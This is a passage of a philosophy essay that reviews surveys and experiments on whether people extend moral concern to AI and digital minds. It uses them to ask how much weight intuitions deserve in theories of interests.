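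In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) come closer to separating feeling from other traits. In May 2024 they surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers, and asked whether society should protect the welfare of various groups for their own sake. They asked separately about AI with and without subjective experience. They defined subjective experience as experiencing the world from a single point of view, including perceptions and feelings such as pleasure and pain. 765 members of the public and 520 researchers answered this question, and the table shows the share who agreed somewhat or strongly.

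| Whose welfare society should protect | US public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96% | 98% |
| Animals | 91% | 91% |
| The environment | 91% | 90% |
| Businesses and organisations | 49% | 47% |
| AI with subjective experience | 43% | 46% |
| AI without subjective experience | 22% | 12% |

Support for protecting AI roughly doubles among the public, and nearly quadruples among researchers, if the AI can feel. But feeling can't be all that matters to these respondents, since about nine in ten would protect the environment, which as a whole presumably feels nothing, and fewer than half would protect an AI that can feel. A biocentrist might take this as evidence that nature has a good of its own.

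The answers about businesses suggest more caution. A company feels nothing and isn't alive, and few philosophers think it has a good apart from the people in it. Yet nearly half of each group would protect companies for their own sake. Many respondents were probably thinking of employees and customers, and when asked about the environment, they may likewise have been thinking of the people and animals that depend on it.

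Low support for protecting an AI that has feelings may also reflect fear. In the same survey, 59% of the public agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it. Someone could believe that an AI has interests and still not want to protect it because she thinks it is dangerous.

The same problem affects the largest experiment on which features of an AI attract moral concern. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) showed 1,163 Americans 13 pairs of imaginary artificial beings and asked which one in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm. In this conjoint experiment, the descriptions varied at random so that the researchers could estimate how much each of 11 features affected the choice. An AI that acted on moral judgements "to a great extent" was about 24 percentage points more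 likely to be chosen than one that didn't do so at all. Expressing emotions added 22 points, recognising emotions and cooperating with people each added 18, and having a humanlike body rather than no body added 16.

The features closest to self-maintenance had smaller effects. Trying hard to avoid damage added 12 points, and acting without human control added 11. If participants had been thinking about interests as Holm or Bruckner does, we might expect these features to have the largest effects. Ladak and colleagues suggest instead that people find AI threatening and give it moral consideration only if it seems friendly. This would explain the results, but friendliness is a poor guide to whether a being can be harmed, since an unfriendly dog feels a kick as much as a friendly one.

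Every being in the experiment was artificial, so the experiment can't show whether origin matters to people. Participants also had to choose one of each pair, even if they thought it wouldn't be wrong to harm either. The researchers asked which being it was more wrong to harm, and so took for granted that both could be harmed. Taylor and Varner deny that machines can be. Dreksler and colleagues similarly asked about protecting an AI's welfare without first asking whether it had any.

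The figures also depend on whom researchers ask. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) drew on 3,500 responses to a US survey in 2021 and 2023 and found that 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. For the next round, in late 2024, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults with 1,510 from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. The two groups differed significantly on 82% of the questions, and the Prolific group showed less moral concern for AI. Differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI explained only about 4% of that gap. The conjoint experiment and the public half of Dreksler's survey recruited through Prolific, so they may understate Americans' moral concern for AI. The answers are also at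 least two years old, and many more people have used AI since.

### A thousand digital pigs

The newest of these studies, *Substratism*, does vary material separately from feeling. Its title means giving AIs less moral weight because they are made of silicon and wires instead of flesh and blood. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder describes its five experiments, which involved more than 2,000 people, in *Substratism, Societal Collapse, & The Origin of Continents*. Participants imagined perfect digital copies of people and pigs, with the same thoughts, memories, and capacity for pleasure and pain as the originals. When they had to choose, they preferred to protect one biological human over roughly 1,000 digital ones, and they made the same choice about pigs.

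If participants accepted the description, this is a striking prejudice. It doesn't look like simple loyalty to their own species, because they discounted digital pigs about as much as digital humans. But participants may not have accepted the description. Someone could care equally about all suffering and think there was only one chance in a thousand that a digital copy felt anything. A thousand copies would then count for about as much to her as one original, and she would give the same answer as someone prejudiced against silicon. Earlier research on attitudes to digital humans gives some support to this explanation, since it attributed most of the reduced concern to doubt that digital minds could feel and less to the material itself.

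The experiments also don't isolate origin. A digital pig differs from a farm pig in its material, but it is also a copy that somebody made, and people may assume that they could make another. To test origin alone, researchers could describe two living pigs that are identical except that one grew from an embryo and engineers assembled the other from chemicals. To test the intuition about plants, they could ask whether acid would be bad for each of Basl and Sandler's two flowers, one evolved and one formed by chance. None of the studies described here ran either test. The railway-station study varied only history, but it asked about naturalness rather than moral concern. *Substratism* did ask about moral concern, but it varied material.

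### How much an intuition should count

Even a perfect survey would show only what people are inclined to believe. If nine in ten people said that nothing is bad for a car, that would not make it true, just as a poll could not settle whether fish feel pain.

But philosophers can't simply ignore such judgements. No instrument can detect interests, so they have to test almost every theory of interests against cases, such as the starving cell, the bacterium with a kill switch and the plant that loses too much water. If a theory contradicts a stable and widely shared judgement, that counts against it. Sapontzis thought the implication that artifacts have interests was too counterintuitive to accept, while Basl, as Moosavi puts it, finds it counterintuitive but "ultimately palatable". Someone who gave intuitions no weight could dismiss the objection, but she would also lose the main reason for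 thinking that acid is bad for a maple, which is where Basl's argument starts.

The judgement that a tree can be harmed but a car can't is stronger evidence against theories that reject it if it is stable and widely shared. The surveys included no question about whether a tree or a car can be harmed, so they don't show that it is. Philosophers certainly don't all share it. Most would accept that cars can't be harmed, but Feinberg, Singer and Kaufman deny that trees can be. This evidence therefore counts more against a theory that gives interests to can openers than against one that denies them to oaks.

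People have formed their intuitions about artifacts from knives, cars and other things that do almost nothing to maintain themselves. Those intuitions may be right about knives and cars, but they are a poor guide to whether a machine that could rebuild itself would have interests.

A more damaging explanation is that people credit the oak with interests only because they are fond of nature. This can't be the whole explanation, because people who want to get rid of the black mould on a bathroom wall will still say that bleach is bad for it. A sentientist can reply that they mean only that bleach stops the mould growing, as water might stop a clock, but even then they aren't saying it out of affection.

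A theory's conflict with a common intuition also counts less against it if the theory can explain why people have that intuition. Basl can say that people deny that cars have interests because those interests never matter in practice, and a sentientist can say that people think the maple has interests because they imagine how they would feel in its place. A biocentrist who relies on self-production has less to explain away, since she agrees with most people about both the maple and the car. She disagrees with some of them about a robot that makes all its own parts, but nobody has encountered one, so people hardly have a settled judgement about it.
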